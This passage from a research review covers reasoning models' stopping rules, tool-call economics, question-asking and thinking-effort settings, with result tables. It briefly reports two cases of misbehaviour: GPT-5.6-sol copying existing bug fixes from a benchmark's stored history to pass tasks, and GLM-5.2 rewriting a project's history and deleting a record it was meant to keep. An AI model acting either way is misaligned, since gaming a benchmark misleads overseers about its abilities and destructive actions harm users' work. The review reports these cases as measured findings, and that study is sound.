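Manvi and colleagues approximately matched the amount of computation each method used. The last column supports their argument that a single score isn't enough, strongly for Qwen3 but only slightly for LFM2. The gains are largest on the AIME, which has just 30 problems.

The forecasts are rough. At the start of a trace, the total variation distance between the predicted grid and the reference figures was about 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. By the end, the model could classify its own answers as right or wrong with 82–88% accuracy, but LFM2-1.2B still failed to flag 31% of its wrong answers.

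### Limiting false stops

A company may care more about limiting how often good answers are cut off than about the average score. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents stopping rules with such a limit. The rules are meant for questions that can't be answered because information is missing, like the paracetamol question that doesn't give the bottle's strength.

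Researchers compared traces on school arithmetic problems with traces on the same problems with a necessary fact removed, and compiled a list of 102 telltale phrases, such as "impossible to determine". One of their rules counts these phrases every 250 tokens, divides the count by the length of the trace so far, and stops the model when the result exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from running the model on answerable questions and recording the highest density in each trace. With 99 such traces and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 values. If a new answerable question comes from the same source, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. Using the highest value in each trace also accounts for repeated checks. A 10,000-token trace gets 40 checks,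 and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about a third of traces on answerable questions would be stopped.

A second rule measures the gaps between the phrases and stops when the gaps are unusually short. Xie and colleagues describe this rule's error limit as an approximation.

They set the thresholds on GSM8K and tested 12 reasoning models on four other question sets. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answerable questions stopped by mistake, and the second is the percentage of unanswerable ones stopped correctly.

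| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of trace | 4.5 / 32.2 | 0.6 / 8.6 | 20.7 / 61.5 | 12.9 / 39.9 |
| Confidence in a trial answer | 5.1 / 37.3 | 2.1 / 18.9 | 16.7 / 62.3 | 20.2 / 52.6 |
| Density of phrases | 5.4 / 70.9 | 5.5 / 48.7 | 3.2 / 73.4 | 2.6 / 75.3 |
| Gaps between phrases | 3.8 / 69.8 | 2.9 / 46.8 | 1.1 / 71.2 | 0.8 / 66.4 |

The guarantee doesn't strictly apply here, because the test questions came from different sources. The phrase-based rules still kept the false-stop rate below 6%, while the rate for the other two signals sometimes reached 20%. Without any rule, the models declined fewer than 10% of the unanswerable questions, and telling them to answer only if confident made little difference on three of the four sets.

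These rules depend on what the model writes, so counting phrases won't help if its reasoning sounds confident and never mentions that a fact is missing.

### Do models already know when to stop?

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that reasoning models can detect when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides this ability. They found that in more than half of the correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems, the model kept reasoning after it first reached the right answer. In one example, it reached the answer in 500 tokens and wrote 452 more.

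This alone is weak evidence because it relies on hindsight. A model that has just found an answer may have no indication that the answer is right, and the remaining steps may be useful checks.

The search experiment by Huang and colleagues is more convincing. They kept the four partial traces with the highest average log-probability per token, rather than having the model write a single trace, and returned the first to reach the end-of-thinking marker. On 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 92% right with 2,609 tokens per response, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling. When they ranked traces by the log-probability of the latest token alone, accuracy fell to 79%. In a wider set of searches, the end marker was usually the top candidate when it appeared in a trace with high average probability.

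The model's probabilities contain information about which short traces are good. But the search had to develop four traces to find a good one, and the token count covers only the trace it returned. The model can therefore recognise a good place to stop when it has alternatives to compare, which it doesn't have when writing a single trace.

Huang and colleagues then used a version of the search, called SAGE, to generate two of every eight practice attempts during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's average response on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell from 5,640 to 3,015 tokens, while accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. The same kind of reinforcement learning without SAGE shortened responses less, to 4,470 tokens. On the 2025 AIME, the SAGE-trained model used 45% fewer tokens than the original model but was 0.7 percentage points less accurate.

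### When the signals mislead

A probe can rank questions correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration in every setting they tested. Miscalibration does no harm if the goal is to abstain on, say, the worst 60% of questions, because only the ranking matters. But an operator who works out that F should be 0.9 can't stop whenever the probe's output drops below 0.9. The operator first has to measure, on questions with known answers, how often traces with that output succeed.

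New kinds of question are a bigger problem. Xie and colleagues tested an earlier probe that detects unanswerable questions, with its threshold set on GSM8K. On the two sets least similar to GSM8K, the probe wrongly stopped 31% of answerable questions with one 14-billion-parameter model and 40–41% with another. The phrase-density rule wrongly stopped 3–6% with the same models and sets.

Other probes have transferred better. A probe that Davidov and colleagues trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself, and BELT's probes, trained only on mathematics, also saved tokens on programming tasks. These probes predict whether the model will succeed, which may be a more general property than whether a question lacks information. The tests also differ. If all of a probe's scores shift upwards on a new set of questions, their order may stay the same,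 but a fixed threshold will stop the model far more or far less often.

Agreement among attempts fails in a different way, because most attempts can agree on a wrong answer. In experiments by Wen, Chen and colleagues, Llama-4 solved AIME 2024 problems in only 5.1% of single attempts, but it was right 29.3% of the time after reviewing its own attempts. A system that stopped as soon as most attempts agreed would have missed many of those answers. Weaker models' attempts can also mislead a reviewer. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 88.1% when it reviewed only its own attempts, but 84.0% when the pool included attempts from weaker models.

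Unanimous agreement can also create false certainty. Suppose that on nine questions out of ten, a model gives the right answer in 90% of attempts, and on the tenth it gives the same wrong answer in 90% of attempts. Eight attempts will then all agree about 43% of the time on either kind of question. A unanimous answer therefore has a 0.9 probability of being right, whether it comes from 8 attempts or 80. At L = 19, where the threshold for answering is 0.95, the system should abstain even though every attempt agrees.

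## When is a search, a tool call or a question to the user worth its price?

More attempts by the same model can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. An outside source may correct it, because the source's errors have different causes. A search, another tool or the user can also supply facts that the model lacks. But outside information costs money and takes time, and it can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

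In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue". Without a search, the model described the colour and got full marks for factual accuracy. A search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The model then wrote about the two teams, and its score fell to 0.58.

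### One optional search

As with a step of thinking, a search is worth making if its expected gain exceeds its cost. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, express that cost as a discount. A right answer earns 1 point without a search and γ points after one, where γ is between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns nothing. The system should search when

**γ × (accuracy after the search) ≥ accuracy without it.**

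Suppose a model is right 55% of the time without a search and 80% of the time with one. It should search if γ is above 0.55/0.80, or about 0.69. At γ = 0.9, searching earns 0.72 points on average, compared with 0.55 for answering at once. At γ = 0.6, searching earns only 0.48, so the model should answer at once.

A fixed deduction c is closer to how providers charge, and with it the search above is worth making if c is below 0.25. OpenAI charges one cent per search, so if we ignore the cost of the tokens in the results, the search is worth making when a right answer is worth more than four cents.

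A fixed deduction also works better when mistakes lose points, because multiplying a negative score by γ would penalize a mistake less after a search than before it.

A penalty for mistakes can make the same search more valuable. Suppose the search finds a clear source 70% of the time. The answer is then 95% likely to be right, compared with 45% when the search finds no clear source. Average accuracy is still 80%. With a penalty of L = 3 points per mistake, the system should abstain if it can't search. If it can, it should answer only when it finds a clear source, which earns 0.7 × (0.95 − 3 × 0.05) = 0.56 points on average. The search is therefore worth 0.56 points, compared with 0.25 when L = 0.

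### Several sources at different prices

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out which source to try first and when to stop. In his model, each source is a closed box containing a prize. The searcher knows the probability of each possible prize and the fee for opening each box, can open any number of boxes, and keeps only the best prize.

The solution gives each box a reservation value z. This is the size of a guaranteed prize that would make the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. It satisfies

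c = the expected value of max(prize − z, 0).

The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each box's reservation value depends only on that box, so the searcher doesn't need to compare every possible order of opening them.

Weitzman's example is a research department that can develop two technologies to save money but will use only one. Without the delays and interest in the original, the figures are:

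| Technology | Development cost | Saving | Value if developed alone | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 100 or 55, equally likely | 62.5 | 70 |
| Omega | 20 | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 28 | 140 |

The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, safer and better on average. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) calculate in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* that starting with omega earns 78 on average, while starting with alpha earns 75. If the department starts with alpha, omega is still worth developing whatever alpha yields, so it always pays for both. Trying the long shot first is useful because a success ends the search and a failure still leaves the safer option.

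If a source either has the answer or doesn't, its reservation value is R − c/h, where R is the value of the answer, c is the penalty for checking the source, and h is the chance that the source has the answer. Suppose R is 1 point. A web search with a penalty of 0.05 and a 50% chance of success has a reservation value of 0.9. A specialist database with a penalty of 0.2 and an 80% chance of success has a reservation value of 0.75. Trying the web first earns 0.75 points on average, compared with 0.69 for trying the database first. A system that already has an answer worth 0.8 points should search the web but not go on to the database.

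Tool use breaks several of Weitzman's assumptions. A search result may be false or, as with "Sky Blue", about the wrong thing, whereas opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals exactly what the prize is worth and never spoils an earlier prize. Websites also copy one another's errors, but Weitzman assumes that the prizes are independent. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) handles related boxes by recalculating the reservation values after each opening. Finally, an agent that books a trip may need results from a calendar, a flight search and a payment system together, whereas in Weitzman's model only the best prize counts.

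Weitzman's searcher also has to open a box before taking its prize, but a coding agent can apply a fix without testing it. Doval (2017) shows in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that being able to take an unopened box can change both the best order for opening boxes and the rule for when to stop. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, finding the best policy is then NP-hard, but a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to inspect can still get at least 80% of the best possible score.

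### Telling a model its own odds

Ding and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on a puzzle of this kind. One of three boxes held a prize, and the model could guess a box or check one. Each check multiplied the reward by γ. Over 100 puzzles, the model followed the paper's optimal policy 23% of the time when the prompt left out the probability that each box held the prize, and 94% when the prompt included these probabilities. With the probabilities included but thinking turned off, it followed the policy only 20% of the time.

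No player could reliably make the best choice without the probabilities, so the result mainly shows that a small model can do the calculation once it has the inputs. The paper's policy is also not quite optimal as stated. It is to guess when one box's probability exceeds γ and otherwise to check the most likely box. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ = 0.6, the policy is to check, which earns 0.48 on average, but guessing immediately earns 0.5.

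For real questions, the odds must be estimated. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to other questions reduced the gap to 3 points. They then gave the model the corrected odds on 1,000 questions, with γ between 0.1 and 0.65.

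| Policy | Questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model chooses, thinking off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model chooses | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model chooses, with corrected odds | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Giving the model the odds raised its average reward by only 0.01, far less than in the puzzle, but changed its behaviour more clearly. With the odds, it searched often when a search reduced the reward slightly and seldom when the reduction was large. Without them, the size of the reduction had only a weak effect on how often it searched.

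In a third test, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code right away, and each action reduced the reward by a set penalty. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. When the model was also given format probabilities, which a tiny model estimated from the file name, the reward rose to 0.268 and the model adapted its choices to the penalties. Including penalties in the training reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to respond to them.

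### Were the calls needed, and did they help?

Wu and colleagues separate three questions about a tool call: whether the model needed help, whether the tool improved the answer, and whether the improvement was large enough to justify the call. They tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model answered every question without the tool, with the tool, and with the choice of whether to use it.

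The table shows factual accuracy, as scored by another language model, on 500 requests to describe things that people had mentioned to ChatGPT. The brackets give the share of requests on which the model searched.

| Model | No search | Always search | Model chooses | Better of the two for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
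| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched, Llama always did, and GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the questions without any overall gain. The last column is too high to be a realistic target, because it shows the score from using the better of two answers, chosen after both were scored. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent room for improvement is probably random variation between its answers.

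The benefit of searching depended heavily on how good GPT-OSS-120B's answer was without it. Searching improved 44% of the poor or middling answers and made 32% of the good ones worse.

Using a calculator can raise or lower a model's accuracy, even though the calculator itself makes no errors. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at squaring very long numbers from 81% to 100%. But on word problems with large numbers, always using one lowered Llama's accuracy from 18% to 2%, because the model often failed to use it properly.

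When Wu and colleagues gave models a price per search and a total budget, most searched less as the price rose but still overspent. None of the models kept their searching under control if the prompt didn't say how many searches remained. They also chose poorly where to spend their budget, like the models that shared a token budget among exam questions.

A probe that reads the model's hidden state can help decide when to search. When searches were limited to at most 40% of questions, using them where the probe predicted the greatest need raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71. The 0.67 baseline was easy to beat, since it allowed every search the model requested until the budget ran out. Probes were better at predicting whether the model needed a search than whether the search would help. Need depends only on the model and the question, while the benefit also depends on what the tool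 returns and how well the model uses it.

### What a single run can't show

An agent may make several calls in one task, and each affects what the agent does next. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a call as the chance of a correct final answer if the agent makes the call, minus the chance if it doesn't. A single run follows only one of these paths, so it can't show whether an agent that searched and answered correctly would also have been right without the search. Repeated runs of both paths could give an estimate, but a task with ten optional calls has 1,024 combinations of calls made and skipped.

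Liu and colleagues estimated the value of tool calls by making a model choose an answer just before and just after each one. They used Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that answers questions about images and can call tools to read text, detect objects or crop the picture. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one, 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the other 78.3% did neither. This measure misses delayed benefits, such as a crop that allows the next tool to read small print.

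Some of the harm seems to come from relying on tools too much. When the model received a fake detector report that an object in plain view was absent, its average probability that the object was visible was 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a correct report. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the average only from 0.14 to 0.46.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small classifier, ToolGate, on a different set of questions to block calls that seemed unlikely to correct an answer. It cut calls per question from 2.73 to 1.00 and token use by 36%, while average accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. This comparison is more convincing than the before-and-after answers because it covers complete runs with and without the classifier.

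A classifier trained on the same kinds of questions as the test raised accuracy to 72.5%. A version given only the tool the agent had chosen reached 72.1%, so particular tools accounted for much of the waste.

Asking the agent to judge whether each call was worthwhile lowered its accuracy to 60.0%, with 5.88 calls per question. Ding and colleagues' model could make this kind of judgment well when the prompt supplied the odds, but this agent had to estimate them itself.

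### Choosing tools before the work starts

Developers can also limit which tools an agent has, because each extra tool takes up space in the prompt and may expose private data. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decides how many tools to keep from the top of a list that another system has ranked by relevance. A set earns 1 point if it contains every tool the task needs, minus a penalty for each tool in it.

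A system that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon when two tools are missing, because adding either one alone doesn't complete the set. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the difference in score between stopping now and stopping at the best later point, giving more weight to mistakes that lost more points.

The results were mixed across 1,343 tasks in five areas. On 67 customer service tasks for an online shop, where all tools had the same price, the method earned 0.400 points per task, compared with 0.352 for stopping once the set of tools seemed complete and 0.277 for giving every task the same number of tools. The best possible stopping points would have earned 0.513. On telecom tasks with unequal prices, the method averaged −0.001, about the same as providing no tools.

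In live runs on the shop tasks, the agent received an average of 4.4 of the 7 information tools. It completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, though the difference could be due to chance. Leaving out a single necessary tool saved little and cut success from 67% to 24%.

### Paying with the user's attention

A question to the user takes time and effort to answer, even though it has no listed price. Suppose that 85% of the parents who ask about paracetamol have the weaker syrup. With L = 9, answering "7.5 millilitres" at once would score 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.5 on average, so the system should decline if it can't ask. If parents can read the label reliably, asking raises the expected score from 0 to 1, before subtracting anything for the parent's time. With L = 0, asking raises it only from 0.85 to 1. A web search adds nothing in either case, because no website shows which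 syrup the parent has. The system could also avoid the question by giving both doses, 7.5 millilitres for the weaker syrup and 3.6 millilitres for the stronger one.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that makes this calculation before each question. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or have. For each possible question, it then predicts the answers, updates its probabilities for each one, and works out how much better its best decision would be. The agent asks the question with the largest gain if that gain exceeds a set penalty for asking. Otherwise, it acts.

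One study used GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash to test a method for deciding when to stop asking the user questions. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping from vague instructions. The reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times that for a correct animal guess, and with the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking for longer when diagnosing. The alternative methods asked a fixed number of questions or continued until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning.

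The table shows Gemini's results on a mixture of the animal and illness games.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The largest gain, 1.36 points, is probably smaller than it looks. When the penalty per question rises by 0.05, the score for asking five questions per game falls by 2.75 points, which corresponds to 55 questions. The scores therefore seem to be totals for 11 games, and the gain would be about 0.12 points per game.

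At the two highest penalties for asking, the agent asked too many questions. With accurate probabilities, its rule would have earned at least 0 on average, the score for never asking. One likely reason is that choosing the question with the highest estimated value favours questions whose value the model has overestimated. The models were also less well calibrated on illnesses than on animals.

The agent applies the same penalty to every question, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A sixth question probably annoys people more than the first. Designers also have to set the penalty by guessing what a user's attention is worth, and the best policy depends on that guess. Among the policies with a fixed number of questions, asking 15 was best when the penalty was 0.01 per question, asking 5 was best at 0.05, and asking none was best at 0.20.

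## Does more thinking make current models more accurate, and readier to decline?

Extra thinking has a listed price, but how much accuracy it adds has to be measured. Researchers have done this on recent models by running the same tasks at several thinking settings.

### What a higher setting adds

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on four sets of tasks. Four models are proprietary (OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5), and four are open (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Two sets call for a single reply per attempt. One has 30 competition problems from AIME 2026, with ten attempts each, and the other has 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with four attempts each. In the other two sets, the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software repairs from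 SWE-Bench Pro, the model works as an agent that runs commands and reads the results over many calls. For each model and task set, only the effort setting changed, while the tasks, the prompts and the software around the agent stayed the same.

The table shows some of the results. Scores for AIME and GPQA are the percentage of attempts that were right, and scores for the other two are the percentage of tasks solved.

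| Tasks | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6-terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6-terra | 72.6 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 |

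Models usually solve more tasks in total at higher effort, but the pattern varies. On AIME, GPT-5.6-terra gained 82 points from a little thinking and only 7 more from a lot. GPT-5.6-luna kept improving on Terminal-Bench up to the highest effort setting, while Inkling scored highest there, at 42.7%, with reasoning turned off. Claude Sonnet 5 shows no trend on the software repairs, although with 44 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

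The last row uses a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro because the project history stored in the original can contain the real fix for the bug. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. Sun and colleagues therefore removed the history and restricted network access. Going from low to extra high had raised GPT-5.6-sol's score from 61.4% to 77.3% in the original version. In the corrected version, it scored 59.1% at both settings, so the extra effort had largely gone into finding the existing fix rather than working one out.

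### Tasks lost at higher effort

When its effort setting was raised from high to extra high, GPT-5.6-sol went from solving 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to solving 73. It solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. Models can also fail questions they had solved at lower effort even when their total rises. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low.

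Each agent task ran only once per setting, so tasks that were solved with less thinking and failed with more don't show that extra thinking spoils answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, whatever the setting. On average, five tasks will succeed in the first run and fail in the second, even though effort makes no difference. If a higher setting does help, raising each task's pass rate from 0.6 to 0.8, an average of 12% of tasks (0.6 × 0.2) will still go from solved to failed. For GPT-5.6-sol, 13 tasks changed between the two settings, splitting 8–5, and 13 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 58% of the time.

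Sun and colleagues looked for the same effect in DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. Its makers had released four runs per task at each setting for five of the eight models. A task counted as solved if any of the four runs succeeded, so a model lost a task only if it failed all four runs at the higher setting. Even so, every model lost at least one task at every step up. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high, falling from 90 solved tasks to 85.

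Four runs at each setting reduce the role of chance but don't remove it. A task with a pass rate of 0.3 at both settings has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower setting and failing all four runs at the higher one. Sun and colleagues say that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort makes any particular task harder to solve. Their evidence supports the weaker point that a single run at a higher setting may fail where a run at the lower setting would have succeeded, but a second run at the same setting may also fail where the first succeeded.

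### The cost of effort on easy tasks

The results on cost are firmer. Sun and colleagues identified the tasks that each model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort could not have produced more successes. On these tasks, the top setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though that is the extreme case. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to extra high multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

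Longer reasoning traces explain only part of the increase in cost. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per easy task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and its number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4. Each call processes the whole history of the task again, so charges for input alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps on Terminal-Bench rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both the lowest and highest effort, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Extra checks can still miss important mistakes. In one task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower setting, but at its maximum setting it rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve, despite checking more.

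Turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much.

These comparisons rely on hindsight, since nobody knows in advance which tasks a model will solve at every effort setting. Extra effort on a task that turns out to be easy may have been a reasonable precaution, and it is wasted only if a workable rule would have avoided it. The models' own judgment doesn't provide such a rule. When Sun and colleagues asked models to read each task and choose the lowest sufficient effort, their choices were not consistently better than random ones.

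### Starting low and escalating

A system does better if it starts at the lowest setting with reasoning on and tries again at the highest only if an outside check rejects the result. Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate what this "naïve laddering" would have solved and what it would have cost, including both attempts.

Laddering solved at least as many tasks as the top setting alone for every model on every set, as it must, because it keeps all the successes of the top setting and adds any from the lowest. The median cost saving across models was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, laddering cost less for four models and more for the other four, by as much as 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For GPT-5.6-sol, it raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%.

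However, laddering had two attempts and the top setting had only one. The DeepSWE data allow a fairer comparison, in which every policy can retry after a failure. The first three columns show the success rate and the average cost per task. The last column shows the extra cost of starting at the top setting per additional task solved.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top | Extra cost per additional success |
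|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 | $16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $127 |

Laddering can save money, but two attempts at the top setting solve the most tasks. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the model and the task. With GPT-5.6-luna, which almost never solves these tasks at low effort, starting at the top is worthwhile if a solved task is worth more than 87 cents. With Claude Sonnet 5, the threshold is $127.

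These figures leave out the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued it at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and assumed the user sits idle while the agent works. On these assumptions, waiting makes up 58–98% of the total cost of agent tasks, and the saving from laddering for GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench grows from 5% to 20%.

Like repeated attempts at one setting, laddering also needs an outside check that rarely accepts wrong results.

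### When thinking can't reach the answer

More effort helps little when the model lacks something that reasoning can't provide. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models 85 visual puzzles, such as tracing a rope through a tangle or counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra high effort multiplied the cost per puzzle by nearly a hundred and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from 2 puzzles to 9. Claude Fable 5 cost up to 31 times as much at higher effort and was no more accurate. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per puzzle.

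More thinking even replaced one kind of error with another. On two of the spot-the-difference tasks, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences with reasoning off. At medium effort and above, it missed all of them and almost always answered that nothing had changed. Tools helped much more than thinking did. When Fable 5 could write and run its own image-processing code, it solved 43 of the 85 puzzles, at $7.63 each. The case resembles the parent's unlabelled bottle of paracetamol, except that the information is in the picture and the model fails to extract it.

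More effort can also raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a series of images from inside a simulated physics apparatus and asked which outside controls had produced the changes over six steps. On 200 such series, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 4 to 10 out of 10 on an apparatus with driven pendulums but fell from 7 to 5 on one that shows stress in a transparent material. That small a fall could easily be chance, which is a less likely explanation for Gemini's overall drop from 31 correct series to 16. Lin and colleagues suggest that extra effort may draw a model's attention to more details of an image without making it read them correctly.

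*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports no significant change with more effort on two tests of reasoning about what other people believe and want. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 at four effort levels on four benchmarks and found that more reasoning doesn't always raise the success rate.

### Does effort follow difficulty?

Within a single setting, the amount a model writes still varies from problem to problem. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models vary this amount sensibly without having been rewarded for brevity. In their task, an outcome depends on two of N variables through a known logical rule, and the model has to identify the pair from the records of several trials. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

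DeepSeek R1's output grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables and to the number of trials. It was longer for "exclusive or" rules, where a single trial rules out fewer pairs. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but as the number grew, they increasingly went through the trials and eliminated the pairs that didn't fit. The Qwen models, however, kept testing pairs when the rule was an "exclusive or". *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B wrote more reasoning tokens on questions that took people longer, after a correction for question length.

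Hu and colleagues conclude that a rational use of resources emerges without any reward for economy. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that larger problems take more writing to work through, as longer multiplications do on paper. Hu and colleagues concede that the extra length might reflect the models' limited ability to keep track of intermediate results. A test of economy would have to keep the problem fixed and vary the penalty for using tokens or the stakes. Models failed that kind of test in the shared-budget exams described earlier, because they used hardly any more tokens on problems worth more points.

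Models also tend to keep reasoning when asked not to. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with their thinking mode off or at its minimum, and then again with an instruction to give the final answer without reasoning. Another model judged whether each reply contained a visible inference step.

| Type of question | Replies with visible reasoning, thinking off | With the strict instruction added |
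|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended (mathematics) | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The strict instruction hardly changed accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but it lowered accuracy on open-ended ones by about 15 percentage points, averaged over the five models whose thinking mode switches off completely. So the models' reasoning persisted most on the questions where it was most useful. Question format itself also affects how often a model reasons visibly. Qwen3-32B showed visible reasoning in 87% of its replies to multiple-choice questions, 37% when Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions as yes-or-no, and 90% when they rewrote them as open-ended. The "none" setting may therefore only move the reasoning into the visible answer, in which case comparing "none" with "low" understates what thinking contributes.

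### Questions that have no answer

Sun and colleagues scored refusals as failures, so their results can't show whether thinking makes a model readier to decline. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *AbstentionBench*, using 20 datasets that mix ordinary questions with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some of these have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much prednisone to give it at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The main measure was how often the model declined to answer these questions or pointed out the problem.

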